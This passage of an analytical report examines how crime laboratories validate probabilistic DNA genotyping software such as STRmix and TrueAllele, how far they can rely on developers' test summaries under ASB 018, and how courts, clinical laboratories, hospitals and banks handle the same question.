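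For four-person mixtures, 38% of the true contributors got a ratio below 1 when the analysts had counted too few people, compared with about 3% when they had counted correctly. Miscounting explains only part of this difference, because analysts tend to miss people who left very little DNA, and such people may get a low ratio even when the count is right. OCME's own explanation gives both causes.

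The five-person row is weaker evidence than it looks, because its results must come from only five mixtures. The analysts correctly counted the contributors in 15 five-person mixtures, which should have produced 75 comparisons with true contributors, but the table has only 25. OCME reports elsewhere that six five-person mixtures would not run until it specified one of the contributors, which explains part of the gap. The four-person row does not have this problem and supports the same conclusion.

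New York recorded 177 likelihood ratios below 1 for true contributors, and 136 of them came from samples in which the analysts had counted too few people. A validation that used the true number of contributors throughout would have missed most of these low ratios.

### What the laboratories made of their errors

New York also tested 34 one-person samples overloaded with DNA. Of these, 26 gave high ratios for the right person and three would not run. The other five gave a ratio of zero, which would have excluded the person whose DNA it was. In four of the five, an overloaded peak had produced an unusually tall artefact that the program treated as a real part of the profile. OCME wrote that such results are "recognizable by trained analysts", who should dilute the sample and run it again.

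Jin and colleagues object that no experiment tested whether analysts would recognise the five false exclusions. (In one passage they call these false positives, but elsewhere they use the correct term.) The objection is a good one, because OCME's staff investigated the results knowing whose DNA was in each tube, whereas an analyst with a crime-scene sample would have to notice the problem without that help. The same report gives some reason to doubt that analysts would notice. OCME traced several false exclusions in its mixtures to artefacts that somebody had accidentally left in the data during a validation, although the laboratory already knew its DNA kit could produce them.

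The laboratory could easily run a direct test by mixing the five bad results in with ordinary ones, giving them to analysts who had not worked on the validation, and counting how many they sent back. The choice of analysts would matter a great deal, because a developer's statisticians might spot problems that a newly trained laboratory analyst would miss.

New York's results on false inclusions are more reassuring. OCME compared its samples with about 10,000 simulated people who had not contributed to them, in about 3.7 million comparisons. Only 0.65% of the ratios were above 1, and one was above 1,000. Up to one ratio above 1,000 in every 1,000 comparisons, or about 3,700 in total, would have been acceptable.

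The one high ratio was 5,472, from a mixture in which the minor contributor had left about 1% of the DNA. OCME attributed it to chance resemblance and wrote that it was "not a failure of STRmix". Jin and colleagues cite this as a case of a laboratory presenting an error as correct behaviour. OCME's position is more convincing, because any method that weighs partial evidence will occasionally give a high ratio for the wrong person, and this one did so very rarely. But the simulated people were unrelated to the true contributor, whose brother would share much more of the profile and could get a high ratio far more often. Colorado and Maryland made mixtures of relatives' DNA to examine a related problem, while the other three reports mention only that the contributors shared varying amounts of DNA.

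Maryland's false positive rate reached 1.3% in some tests and its false negative rate reached 16%, and the laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected". That conclusion is hard to interpret. ASB 018 defines validation as a check against predetermined specifications, but Jin and colleagues found that the reports often used words such as "high", "close" and "intuitive" instead of stating any. If Maryland did not decide beforehand how many false negatives would be too many, no result could have shown that the software had failed. Maryland also entered the true number of contributors, so the 16% does not include errors caused by analysts miscounting them.

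The laboratories also differed greatly in how much they tested. Maryland tested sensitivity and specificity on 30 two-person and 17 five-person mixtures, while New York's v2.7 validation used 169 and 40. Maryland used one four-person sample to measure how much the ratio varies from run to run, and New York used eight samples of various kinds. None of the reports explained why its numbers were sufficient.

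### Limits on use

According to Jin and colleagues, none of the four laboratories used the errors it had seen to rule out any type of sample. After several false negatives, Colorado advised its analysts to "exhibit caution" in such situations. New York treats any ratio between 0.001 and 1,000 as "uninformative" and reports it as supporting neither side. This range covers most of the weak results, including many of the ratios below 1 in the table above. But a true contributor's ratio of zero falls outside it, and the range is the same for every sample. A laboratory that miscounts most of its five-person mixtures would have good reason to treat them differently from two-person ones.

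The laboratories may still have such limits. Under clause 4.3 of ASB 018, the rules for casework go into interpretation protocols based on the validation, and Jin and colleagues did not include this clause in the 16 requirements they checked. NYC OCME's *Interpretation of PowerPlex® Fusion data run on 3500xL* (2026) is a manual of this kind and draws partly on validation studies. Some laboratories must have set limits, because the courts in Ortiz and Johnston excluded results from samples that fell outside them.

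The finding is therefore about the published reports. Someone who has only the report cannot tell which samples the laboratory considers too difficult to analyze, and may have trouble inferring this from the data. The reports describe many of their test mixtures only as having "varying" amounts and proportions of DNA. New York's v2.4 report plots the ratios for non-contributors as dots on a chart without giving exact values, even though some of the dots are false positives.

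### Whether all five comply

The finding that all five reports comply depends on a very lenient test. Five of the 16 requirements were impossible to fail as Jin and colleagues read them. Three of these were met if a validation and a report existed. The other two limit an internal validation to conditions that the developmental validation covered, and Jin and colleagues considered them always met because ASB 018 defines developmental validation so broadly that it could include the internal one. A sixth requirement, on software updates, applied to only two reports.

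For the other clauses, Jin and colleagues accepted almost any relevant passage. For clause 4.1.6, on the choice of test samples, they accepted a closing remark that the software was fit for its purpose. For clause 4.1, it was enough that the laboratory had reviewed the study, although the binding text requires more. They were deliberately lenient, and their argument is strongest if every report complies.

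A stricter assessor might well fail some of them. Colorado is most at risk under clause 4.1. If the clause requires a laboratory's own staff to run the tests, and ESR ran them, Colorado did not comply. If a laboratory may delegate the tests but must direct them, Colorado complied only if it chose the tests and the samples, which is unclear from the memo. New York's v2.4 report raises the same question, but only because of a copyright notice.

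Palm Beach could fail on precision, which clause 4.1.3 requires an internal validation to address. The laboratory suggested that its earlier validation of version 2.4 and its new sensitivity and specificity tests were enough, and it did not measure how much the ratios varied in version 2.6.2. Jin and colleagues counted that as addressing precision, but an assessor who expected measurements from the version analysts were about to use probably would not.

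All five audits are at risk of failing clause 4.1.6, including the one by Maryland, the only laboratory that claims compliance. No laboratory stated the range of samples it intended to interpret, so nobody can compare the test mixtures with that range. An assessor could reasonably ask how each laboratory chose its samples. The published reports don't explain this, though the laboratories may have records that an assessor could request on site.

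For the three older reports, the question is hypothetical, because the standard did not exist when the laboratories wrote them. Jin and colleagues note that none of these laboratories later posted an updated report in the repository, and take this as a sign that the laboratories considered their audits compliant. This inference is weak, because ASB 018 only advises laboratories to review old validations, and nobody has to post anything in the repository.

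### How far the evidence reaches

All five reports concern one product, STRmix, and are a small share of the hundred or so that Jin and colleagues estimate must exist for US laboratories that use it. The sample could have been larger, since Butler tabulates 20 publicly accessible summaries of internal validations of DNA interpretation software. The four laboratories also volunteered their reports, and a laboratory embarrassed by its validation would be less likely to do so.

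The five reports share a template, so the same omission in all five is not five independent pieces of evidence that laboratories tend to make it. But if the omission comes from the template, it may recur wherever laboratories use that template.

Jin and colleagues studied documents and did not watch anyone work. They expect the reports to be accurate because laboratories typically submit them in court. That is reasonable, but an accurate report can still leave out who did the work. Interviews with the people in Colorado and at ESR would clarify the division of labour more than a closer reading of the memo would.

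Dan Krane and Nathaniel Adams, who co-wrote the paper, frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve this kind of software. The paper discloses this and adds that their experience directed the analysis towards practices that create risks for defendants. The first author judged whether each report complied, and consulted Adams where the wording or study design was unclear. A laboratory director might therefore have picked different passages, such as the single ratio above 1,000 in 3.7 million comparisons. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and the count of 25 underestimates in 40 mixtures matches New York's own table.

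STRmix's makers had already responded with data to an earlier critic, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which had wanted more testing of complex mixtures. STRmix's *Published in FSI* announced a paper that pooled validation results for 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories, 28 of which already used the program in casework. Pooled results are good evidence about the program but much weaker evidence about one laboratory's analysts, who may count contributors better or worse than average.

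## When a laboratory can rely on a developer's audit summary

Most laboratories that license DNA interpretation software also receive the developer's account of its test results. The developer has usually tested the program on many more mixtures than one laboratory could prepare. Often the account is an audit summary, which describes the tests briefly and omits the data needed to repeat or check them. A laboratory relies on the summary when it uses the developer's result instead of running its own test.

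Whether it should do so depends on what the result is meant to show. "This program is validated" can mean any or all of the following:

- The code calculates what the statistical model says it should.
- The method works on a stated range of samples.
- It works with this laboratory's equipment and settings.
- It works in the hands of this laboratory's analysts.

### Which claims carry over to a new laboratory

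A given version of a program does the same calculations in every laboratory, so almost all of a developer's evidence about the code applies wherever that version is used. Few laboratories could produce this evidence themselves. The UK's Forensic Science Regulator, in *Software validation for DNA mixture interpretation*, points out that checking a complex mixture by hand is impracticable. The regulator suggests that two programmers independently write the program in different languages, so that the developer can run both versions on the same data and compare the answers. The developer's tests should exercise at least 80% of the code, and its test report should list any faults it has decided to accept. A crime laboratory without the source code can only confirm that it has installed the version the developer tested, and that its copy reproduces the developer's answers on some of the developer's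 files.

Evidence about a program's code applies only to the version tested. The Forensic Science Regulator wants developers to repeat their tests after every bug fix, because a change to one part of a program can affect another, and suggests that users compare each new version with the old one on the same data. US practice is less strict. ASB 018 lets a laboratory do no test after a software change if it records its reasons, and the AAFS Standards Board rejected a commenter's request to require at least a functional test every time. A summary of tests on version 2.6 is therefore weak evidence about version 2.9, unless the developer also lists the changes in between and shows that they did not affect the results.

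If a developer has shown that its program performs well on four-person mixtures, a laboratory that uses the same DNA kit on similar mixtures can expect close to the same performance. But the mixtures have to be similar in several ways at once, including the number of people and the amount of DNA. Suppose a developer tested five-person mixtures with plenty of DNA and two-person mixtures with very little. Its summary could truthfully list both "five-person" and "low-DNA" samples, although the developer never tested a five-person mixture with very little DNA, which is the hardest kind and a common one on guns and door handles.

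In the comment record for the AAFS Standards Board's *Standard 018*, one commenter asked whether a laboratory that had tested three-person mixtures only down to one nanogram of DNA could interpret such a mixture with less. The commenter wanted the standard to caution against going beyond the tested limits. The board strengthened some of the testing requirements but declined to go further because it thought more detail would be too prescriptive.

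A laboratory can rely on little of a developer's evidence about equipment and settings. SWGDAM's draft module on validating this kind of software lists several values that a laboratory may have to establish for each of its DNA kits and instruments. They include the height at which a peak counts as signal, how often stray peaks appear, how large the usual copying artefacts are, and the point at which the instrument can no longer measure a strong signal accurately. The laboratory must then validate the program on data it did not use to set these values. Some programs need less of this work. Cybergenetics, for instance, considers SWGDAM's older guideline on in-house settings inapplicable to TrueAllele. But TrueAllele still interprets data from the laboratory's instruments, and a developer cannot know how well a particular laboratory maintains them.

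A laboratory's office equipment can also limit how it uses the software. The San Diego police laboratory could not use STRmix on mixtures of five or more people before 2016 because the number of possible combinations crashed its analysts' computers, according to the ruling in FindLaw's *United States of America v. Francisco Ortiz*. The laboratory could not have learned of this problem from a developer's summary.

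A developer can hardly test from a distance how well a laboratory's analysts work. Even pooled results from many laboratories, like those the STRmix developers published, show only what is typical.

### A developer's error rate at a new laboratory

The error rates in this example are invented. A developer tests its program on five-person DNA mixtures and enters the true number of contributors each time. The program wrongly excludes 2% of the people whose DNA is in the mixtures. The developer then enters four contributors instead of five, and the rate rises to 20%. The developer reports only the 2% rate in its summary.

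A laboratory buys the program. Its analysts underestimate 62.5% of five-person mixtures, as New York's did when they got 25 of 40 too low, and they count the rest correctly. The laboratory's expected rate of false exclusions is

0.375 × 2% + 0.625 × 20% = 13.25%

That is more than six times the rate in the summary, even though the program behaves the same way at both places and every statement in the summary is true.

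Each ten-percentage-point increase in underestimates adds 1.8 points to the rate. The next table combines the invented error rates with the rates at which real analysts have undercounted five-person mixtures. The San Diego and 31-laboratory figures come from the Ortiz ruling.

| Whose count | Five-person mixtures underestimated | Expected false exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Developer enters the true number | 0% | 2% |
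| San Diego police laboratory, 2016 | 45% | 10.1% |
| New York, 2021 | 62.5% | 13.25% |
| 31 laboratories, pooled by STRmix's developers, 2018 | 64% | 13.5% |

The developer could make its result far more useful by publishing both rates. The laboratory would then need only its own rate of miscounting, which it could measure easily and without running the software. It could give analysts charts from mixtures whose composition is known to the laboratory but not to them, ask how many people contributed to each, and compare their answers with the true numbers.

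This would still give only a rough forecast. The calculation assumes that the mixtures analysts undercount are like those for which the developer enters the wrong number on purpose. New York's results suggested that analysts are more likely to undercount mixtures that are also difficult for the program. The developer's 20% is an average over easy and hard mixtures, so it may be too low for the mixtures that analysts get wrong. For the same reason, 2% may be too high for the ones they get right. The laboratory can find out only by running the program on known mixtures with its analysts' own estimates.

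Analysts also sometimes overcount contributors, which has different effects from undercounting them. SWGDAM's *Guidelines for the Use of Probabilistic Genotyping with Autosomal STR Typing Results* (2025) warn that a higher number of contributors can increase chance support for someone who left no DNA and reduce support for someone who did. A developer that reports only the effect of undercounting leaves out the error more likely to incriminate an innocent person.

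A laboratory's procedures can limit the errors caused by miscounting the contributors to a DNA sample. When an analyst cannot decide between three and four contributors, SWGDAM suggests calculating a likelihood ratio for each. If one calculation excludes the person of interest and the other does not, the analyst at least knows that the result depends on the count. SWGDAM's guidelines also forbid analysts to look at that person's profile while counting. Two laboratories with equally skilled analysts could therefore have quite different error rates if their procedures differ, even though a developer's summary would be the same for both.

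### What a small test can show

The obvious remedy is for the laboratory to run its own tests, but these are usually small. If a method's true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a laboratory finds no errors in 17 trials, it can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 16%. With 40 trials, the limit falls to about 7%. Maryland's 2024 validation included 17 five-person mixtures and New York's 2021 validation included 40, although both laboratories' results contained errors. A laboratory would need 149 trials without an error to claim a rate below 2%.

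If the invented laboratory with the 13.25% error rate ran 17 trials, it would have about a 9% chance of seeing no errors and concluding that its results agreed with the developer's 2%. With 40 trials, that chance would fall to about 0.3%.

Each five-person mixture allows five comparisons with a true contributor, so 17 mixtures give 85 comparisons, and 85 independent trials without an error would put the limit at about 3.5%. But the 85 comparisons provide less evidence than 85 independent trials, because one wrong count can spoil the results for several contributors to the same mixture, and laboratories often use the same few volunteers in many mixtures. A summary should also give the number of mixtures and volunteers, because the number of comparisons alone makes the test look larger than it was.

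The best reason for a laboratory to rely on a developer is that the laboratory's own dataset is small. No single laboratory is likely to test as many mixtures as the STRmix developers' pooled study, which included 2,825. The larger dataset is better evidence than the laboratory's own for questions about the code, or about kinds of sample that both parties tested under similar conditions.

A laboratory can use the developer's large study to set its expectations, then run a small test of its own to look for a serious departure from them. Forty trials would almost certainly reveal an error rate of 13%, but they could not distinguish 2% from 4%.

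### What a summary has to disclose

The laboratory has to compare the developer's test conditions with its own, so a summary is useful only if it gives those conditions.

| Claim | Can a developer's result carry it? | What the summary must disclose | What the laboratory still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code follows the model | Yes, for the same version | Version, method of checking, known faults, changes since | Confirm the version and the installation |
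| The method works on a range of samples | Yes, for similar samples and the same kind of data | Number of mixtures for each combination of contributors, DNA amount and proportions, with errors for each | Compare the range with its casework, and test a sample of it |
| It works with this equipment and these settings | Only in small part | Kits, instruments and settings used | Establish its own settings and test them on new data |
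| It works in these analysts' hands | No | Who counted the contributors, what they knew, and the error rates for wrong counts | Test its analysts on mixtures whose composition they do not know |

The summary must also explain what the developer counted as an error. Some testers might call any ratio below 1 for a true contributor a false exclusion, while others might count only a ratio of zero. New York reports everything between 0.001 and 1,000 as uninformative, so it could not use either definition to work out how often it would report a false exclusion. The developer should also state how many mixtures the program failed to run and how many it left out of the results, since an error rate can look good because difficult samples are missing.

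Cybergenetics' compliance document for ASB 018, *TrueAllele Casework System* (2023), summarizes studies in a table. The table lists 15 studies of false exclusions, 21 of false inclusions, four of chemicals that interfere with DNA copying, and one of stray peaks. It gives no error rates. A laboratory director could use the table to find the relevant studies, but not to decide whether TrueAllele works well enough.

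Cybergenetics offers the full studies on request and says it provides all of them in any case that calls for disclosure. This makes its summary much better than one with no studies available to support it. But the laboratory has to ask for the studies and read them, and nobody can tell from the summary whether it has.

### The summary statement in Annex A

ASB 018 requires laboratories to obtain much less than this. Its only requirement for what a laboratory must hold from the developer's studies is in Annex A, which states that laboratories "shall have a summary statement" of the types of sample the developer used in its developmental validation.

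The requirement to keep a summary began with a comment in the November 2018 round, which proposed that the laboratory "shall retain a copy of the developmental validation". The commenter argued that a laboratory needs the studies to understand the method's limits and know whether it is exceeding them. The AAFS Standards Board partly accepted the comment, answering that Annex A covered the point with a sentence that laboratories "should" have a summary statement. In the published version "should" became "shall", so laboratories are required to keep a summary, but not the studies themselves.

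Another change made the statement less informative. The board's reply referred to the sample types "for which the product has been validated", while the published sentence refers to those the developer used. Read literally, the published sentence means that a developer that tested five-person mixtures would list them in the statement even if the program handled them badly. The board probably did not intend this, since the published sentence is ungrammatical and looks like a hasty edit.

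Clause 4.1.3 forbids a laboratory's own validation from going beyond the conditions that the developer tested, and the laboratory can use a list of sample types to check whether it would. The list does not show how often the program erred, how many mixtures of each type the developer tested, or who counted the contributors.

The same entry in Annex A is much stricter about the laboratory's own studies. The AAFS Standards Board expects the laboratory to keep those results for third parties to examine, in enough detail to reproduce the work. A defence expert can therefore ask the laboratory for the evidence behind its internal validation, but the laboratory may have only a list for the developmental validation. Clause 4.2 helps by requiring the science behind the software to appear in peer-reviewed journals, but it covers only the model and the algorithms and does not mention test results.

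Laboratories treat this part of the standard as an obligation. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details* lists eleven laboratories of the Texas Department of Public Safety that have adopted ASB 018. From October 2023 until May 2025, the entry listed "Annex A 4.5, 5" as provisions they had not yet implemented. Annex A 4.5 covers both the summary statement and the rules on the laboratory's own records, so either could have been the missing item. The laboratories have reported full implementation since 10 May 2025.

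### Other forensic rules on borrowed evidence

The Forensic Science Regulator's guidance comes closest to a general test for reliance. It allows a laboratory to do less work of its own if the evidence from a third party (which here includes the developer) is "relevant, available and adequate". A summary that lists only sample types might help to show that the evidence is relevant, but could not show that it is adequate.

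The guidance also divides the work more clearly than ASB 018 does. When a laboratory buys a commercial program, the supplier validates the statistical model, tests the code and checks that the program's functions work. The laboratory tests the whole process in which it will use the program. Both define their requirements, assess the risks, set acceptance criteria in advance and write a report. The laboratory must show that it can perform the method correctly with its own staff, equipment, procedures and premises. This UK wording excludes the developer's employees from at least the part of the test that concerns the laboratory's competence, whereas ASB 018 has only the phrase "within the laboratory", which allows them to take part.

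The UK guidance calls for most of the documents that the American commenter asked for and the AAFS Standards Board refused. They belong in a "validation library" that contains the specification, the risk assessment, the test plan, a full statistical description and a report with summaries of the data. If the validation relies on material published elsewhere, the library should include a copy, because web pages disappear. The library should last for as long as the method is in use or anyone may challenge its results in court. The regulator also wants a document of about two pages for the courts on the software's strengths and weaknesses.

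Some of the guidance is less demanding. It accepts validation studies from a supplier's website if the supplier has a well-established reputation for meeting the forensic community's quality requirements. Reputation is poor evidence about a new version of a program, and the regulator's own three-part test is a better guide. The guidance also allows a supplier to commission a confidential review of its statistical model from an outside expert instead of a journal article. The laboratory would receive the review, so it could at least judge the expert's reasons.

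ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, distinguishes verification from validation. As the regulator quotes it, verification is objective evidence that an item fulfils specified requirements, and validation is verification where those requirements are "adequate for an intended use". A developer can show that its program meets a specification, but the laboratory decides what it will use the program for, so it has to judge whether the specification is good enough for that use. The regulator notes that ISO/IEC 17025 gives little guidance on how to validate software, and the definitions do not specify who must carry out verification or validation.

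US rules on sharing data within a laboratory system are another indication of which test results a laboratory can accept from elsewhere. Laboratory sites within a state police force share an employer and often a protocol, so they should be able to rely on one another more safely than on a developer. The FBI's standards allow such sites to share internal validation data, according to SWGDAM. But SWGDAM's draft overview still requires each site to check that the software runs reliably there, keep a summary of the shared data, and do its own studies of precision and accuracy, sensitivity, and contamination. A developer's results should not replace these tests if results from another site in the same system cannot.

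However, the list of site-specific studies omits mixture studies, which a laboratory uses to write its rules for estimating the number of contributors. One site could therefore supply the mixture results for every site in a system, and analysts at the other sites might never take part in a test that showed how often they miscount contributors. OSAC's 2016 draft was even more lenient, since it called for no local tests at sites that shared a validation.

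When a laboratory relies on another laboratory's developmental studies, SWGDAM's draft overview requires publications that are "available and accessible". The draft does not require the relying laboratory to keep copies, but a private summary would not be enough.

Several of these documents are not yet in force, or have been overtaken:

| Document | Status | What a laboratory may borrow | What it must do itself |
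|---|---|---|---|
| OSAC draft, 2016 | Replaced by ASB 018 | Developer's developmental studies, and internal validation from other sites with the same protocol | Internal validation, once for the whole system |
| ASB 018, 2020 | Current edition | Developmental studies | Internal validation |
| FBI quality standards, 2025 | In force | Internal validation data from other sites in its system | Some tests at each site |
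| SWGDAM overview and software module | Drafts with no effective date | Published developmental studies, and data from other sites | Site-specific tests |
| SWGDAM guidelines on using the software | In force since 11 April 2025 | Not covered | Set its own procedure for counting contributors |
| UK guidance, Issue 2 | Last updated July 2024 | Evidence that is relevant, available and adequate | Tests with its own staff and equipment |

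The FBI standards take precedence if SWGDAM's guidelines conflict with them. The UK guidance still refers to the regulator's older Codes of Practice and Conduct, but the rules now in force are in the *Forensic science activities statutory code of practice version 2* (2025), which replaced the first version on 2 October 2025.

### What US courts have accepted from developers

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, federal judges ask whether a scientific method is reliable and whether the expert applied it reliably to the facts of the case. A developer's studies can provide much of the evidence that the method is reliable, but whether it was applied reliably depends largely on the laboratory.

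Courts have generally not required studies of a method to be written by people independent of its developer. In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), before the US District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, the defence objected that the peer review of TrueAllele had not been independent. The judge drew on *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), in which the Sixth Circuit held that peer review "does not demand independent authorship" because anonymous reviewers supply the independence. The Sixth Circuit counted more than 50 peer-reviewed articles on STRmix, at least two of them by people unconnected with its development.

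Peer review is a limited check on software because reviewers usually read a paper without running the program or examining the raw data, so they can catch a bad argument more easily than a bug. The Sixth Circuit in Gissantaner had evidence besides the developer's articles. The Michigan State Police laboratory had tested its own copy of STRmix on mixtures it had made, and the court mentioned this in the program's favour.

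In Anderson, the program's developer also did the analysis, an unusual arrangement that limits the case's value to other laboratories. The Pennsylvania State Police laboratory found several people's DNA on a pistol and could not say whether Anderson's was among it. The police then sent the sample to Cybergenetics, whose program, TrueAllele, produced a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. Cybergenetics's studies therefore came much closer to testing the people who did the work than they would at an ordinary crime laboratory. A laboratory that runs TrueAllele with its own analysts cannot rely on those studies to show how well its analysts use the program, even though the court found that the system complied with the relevant standards.

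In United States v. Lewis (2020), as the Ortiz ruling recounts, a federal court in Minnesota examined a multi-laboratory validation study by STRmix's developers and another by the FBI, which covered mixtures of two to five people. The court accepted that the studies established the method's validity, but only for complex mixtures of up to four people.

*United States v. Ortiz* (2024), from the US District Court for the Southern District of California, has the most detailed treatment of the limits of a laboratory's own validation. San Diego police had found a handgun in a car with four people in it. The laboratory's analyst judged that five people had left DNA on the gun, and STRmix returned a likelihood ratio of 542 million for Francisco Ortiz. The laboratory had validated the program for up to five contributors. It treated mixtures of six as unsuitable, and neither it nor the developer had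 validated STRmix for them.

The dispute was about whether the sample exceeded the laboratory's tested range. Dan Krane, the defence expert, saw twelve peaks at several locations, which would mean at least six people. The analyst thought two of the twelve were artefacts. The judge decided that the analyst had probably counted too few people, because the sample was smaller than recommended and repeated runs had used up some of it, so some peaks may have been lost. The judge also noted that two of the people in the car were a mother and daughter, whose DNA would overlap, and that nobody had told the analyst about them.

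The judge also relied on studies of how often analysts miscount, including one by STRmix's developers. In that study, to which the San Diego laboratory had contributed data, analysts at 31 laboratories undercounted 64% of the five-person mixtures and all of the six-person ones. Ortiz did not dispute that STRmix works for up to five people, so the developers' evidence about the program went unchallenged. But their evidence about analysts helped to exclude the result. The court could use that evidence only because the developers had published the rates of miscounting along with the program's results.

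A limit on the number of contributors is therefore only as reliable as the analyst's count. The laboratory's rule against interpreting six-person mixtures was sensible, but it could not work if analysts counted six people as five. A laboratory that wants to rely on such a limit needs to know how often its analysts will put a sample on the wrong side of it.

Other courts have excluded evidence on similar grounds, including in *United States v. Johnston* (2025), which Jin and colleagues cite alongside *Ortiz*. In *United States v. Williams* (2019), a federal court in northern California excluded a result because the number of contributors and the amount of DNA were in doubt, and the laboratory had not validated the program for a higher number of contributors. The Ninth Circuit cited *Williams* and *Ortiz* in *United States v. Jazzmon Russell*, noting that a lack of proper validation may make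 DNA evidence unreliable. It could not conclude that admitting the DNA evidence against Russell had been harmless.

The developer in Ortiz had not studied six-person mixtures, so the case leaves open what should happen when the developer has tested a kind of sample and the laboratory has not. Under ASB 018, the developer's study would not be enough, because the laboratory's own tests must cover the kinds of samples it intends to interpret. But a judge does not have to follow ASB 018. The Sixth Circuit held in Gissantaner that disputes over how an expert applied a sound method should ordinarily go to the jury. A judge who took that view could accept the developer's study as proof that the method works and let the defence question the analyst about the tests the laboratory did not do.

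## Rules for clinics, banks, employers and the EU market that name who must test

ASB 018 leaves crime laboratories to work out who should run the tests, but rules in other fields are clearer. Federal law requires US clinical laboratories to check the tests they buy, US bank regulators hold the bank responsible for testing, New York City makes the employer responsible, and the EU AI Act puts most of the duty on the developer. The rules differ on how much the user may rely on the developer's work, and evidence from New York suggests that naming a responsible party does not guarantee an audit.

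### Clinical laboratories and hospitals

A clinical laboratory, much like a crime laboratory, buys test systems that someone else developed, runs them on samples from people, and reports results that others act on. A federal regulation, 42 CFR 493.1253, divides the work between the laboratory and the developer, which it calls the manufacturer. In the text that CustomsMobile's *Standard* reproduces as of February 2026, a laboratory that introduces an unmodified, FDA-cleared or approved test must demonstrate that it can obtain performance comparable to the developer's in accuracy, precision and the range of results it can report. The laboratory must also check that the developer's normal values suit its own patients, and it must do all this before it reports a patient's result.

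The words "it can obtain" nearly settle the question that ASB 018 leaves open. If the developer's technician installs the analyser and runs the samples, good results show only that the technician can get them. The regulation doesn't expressly forbid the technician to help, but the laboratory has to show its own ability, and related provisions make its director responsible for ensuring that verification procedures are adequate and that staff perform the tests properly.

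The laboratory has much more to do if it changes the test. If it buys a test that the FDA cleared for blood and runs it on saliva, the developer's figures no longer apply. The laboratory must then establish the test's performance itself, including the smallest amount the test can detect and the substances that interfere with it. The same duty applies to tests that a laboratory builds and to tests whose developer supplies no performance figures. According to FindLaw's *Standard*, the laboratory must also establish any other characteristic that the test's performance requires, and document all of the work.

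A clinical laboratory can safely rely on a developer's studies more than a crime laboratory can, because the FDA has usually reviewed the developer's evidence for a cleared or approved test. The FDA seldom runs the test itself, but it is a third party that can refuse to clear or approve it. ASB 018 does not require such a review of a developer's studies.

The regulation sets no sample sizes, and laboratories often use small ones. A developer's normal range should contain 95% of healthy people. A common check, from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, is to test 20 healthy local people and accept the range if no more than two fall outside it. If a proportion q of healthy local people really fall outside, the chance of accepting the range is

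(1 − q)²⁰ + 20q(1 − q)¹⁹ + 190q²(1 − q)¹⁸

The range passes about 92% of the time when q is 5%, as it should be, and still passes about 21% of the time when q is 20%. As with crime laboratories' small tests, many moderate mismatches between the developer's population and the laboratory's will therefore go unnoticed.

Laboratories must keep their verification records for as long as they use the test, and for at least two years. Inspectors can read these records, but laboratories do not have to publish them, so outsiders cannot easily tell how well laboratories verify their tests.

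The regulation covers laboratory tests, so it applies to an AI program that is part of one. It does not apply to software that warns ward staff about possible sepsis or predicts which patients will return after discharge. Much of the guidance on testing those tools is voluntary. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health organisations and technology companies, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It advises hospitals to ask developers how they tested a tool, to consider whether the tests suit their own patients, and to monitor the tool once it is in use.

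In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and most of those got models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals that built their own models or had higher operating margins were more likely to test. From a safety point of view, hospitals that buy all their models from a developer have the greatest need to test, because they know the least about how those models work.

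Federal figures for 2024 are higher. The US health department's technology policy office reported in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. Differences between the two surveys' questions may explain part of the rise. Both surveys rely on hospitals' own reports, and neither shows whether the tests were good.

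### Banks and the models they cannot open

Banks have long used models whose code they cannot see, such as credit scores and fraud detectors. In 2011, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote in its guidance, "Banks are expected to validate their own use of vendor products" (OCC, 2011). The vendor is usually the developer.

Under the 2011 guidance, the bank was also to require evidence from the developer about the model's components, design and intended use. The developer was to supply test results, indicate where the model might not work, and monitor its performance over time. The bank then had to check whether the developer's data resembled its own customers, justify any customisation, and track the model's results using its own outcomes. If the developer withheld the code, the bank could rely more on sensitivity analysis, which changes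 an input slightly and checks whether the output moves sensibly, and on benchmarking, which compares the model with a different model or data source.

A bank can learn a lot this way. For example, a developer might supply a credit score without its code and state that 3% of borrowers in a certain band default within two years. The bank applies the score to 2,000 of its past borrowers in that band and finds 100 defaults, where the developer's rate predicts 60. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be √(2,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 7.6, and the excess would be more than five standard deviations. Defaults are not independent, because a factory closure can ruin many borrowers in one town at once. The bank would know not to rely on the 3%, but it would still have to find out whether the score or the local economy explained the excess.

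Crime laboratories cannot test their software this way on casework, because they rarely learn for certain whose DNA was on a piece of evidence. Banks' records are also incomplete. They cover defaults only among people who received loans, so they do not show how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies jointly replaced the 2011 text with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). Its principles still apply to models whose developers withhold code, data or methods. It calls validation of these products, "either by internal or outside parties", an important element of managing risk. Under the guidance, sound practice includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance, and continuing to monitor whether it remains accurate and fit for purpose.

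A bank may therefore hire a consultant to validate a purchased model, as many did under the old guidance. RiskSpan's *Validating Vendor Models*, a page by a consultancy that does this work, lists the usual obstacles: the validator often cannot interview the developer, read the code or see the development data, and cannot tell what the custom settings do. Hiring an independent consultant does not remove these obstacles.

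The new guidance does not rule out the developer as the "outside party". But it calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing to get changes made. A developer that validated its own model for a bank would have trouble meeting that description. The agencies also state that the quality of a validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk staff, and that a bank using outside help should oversee it properly.

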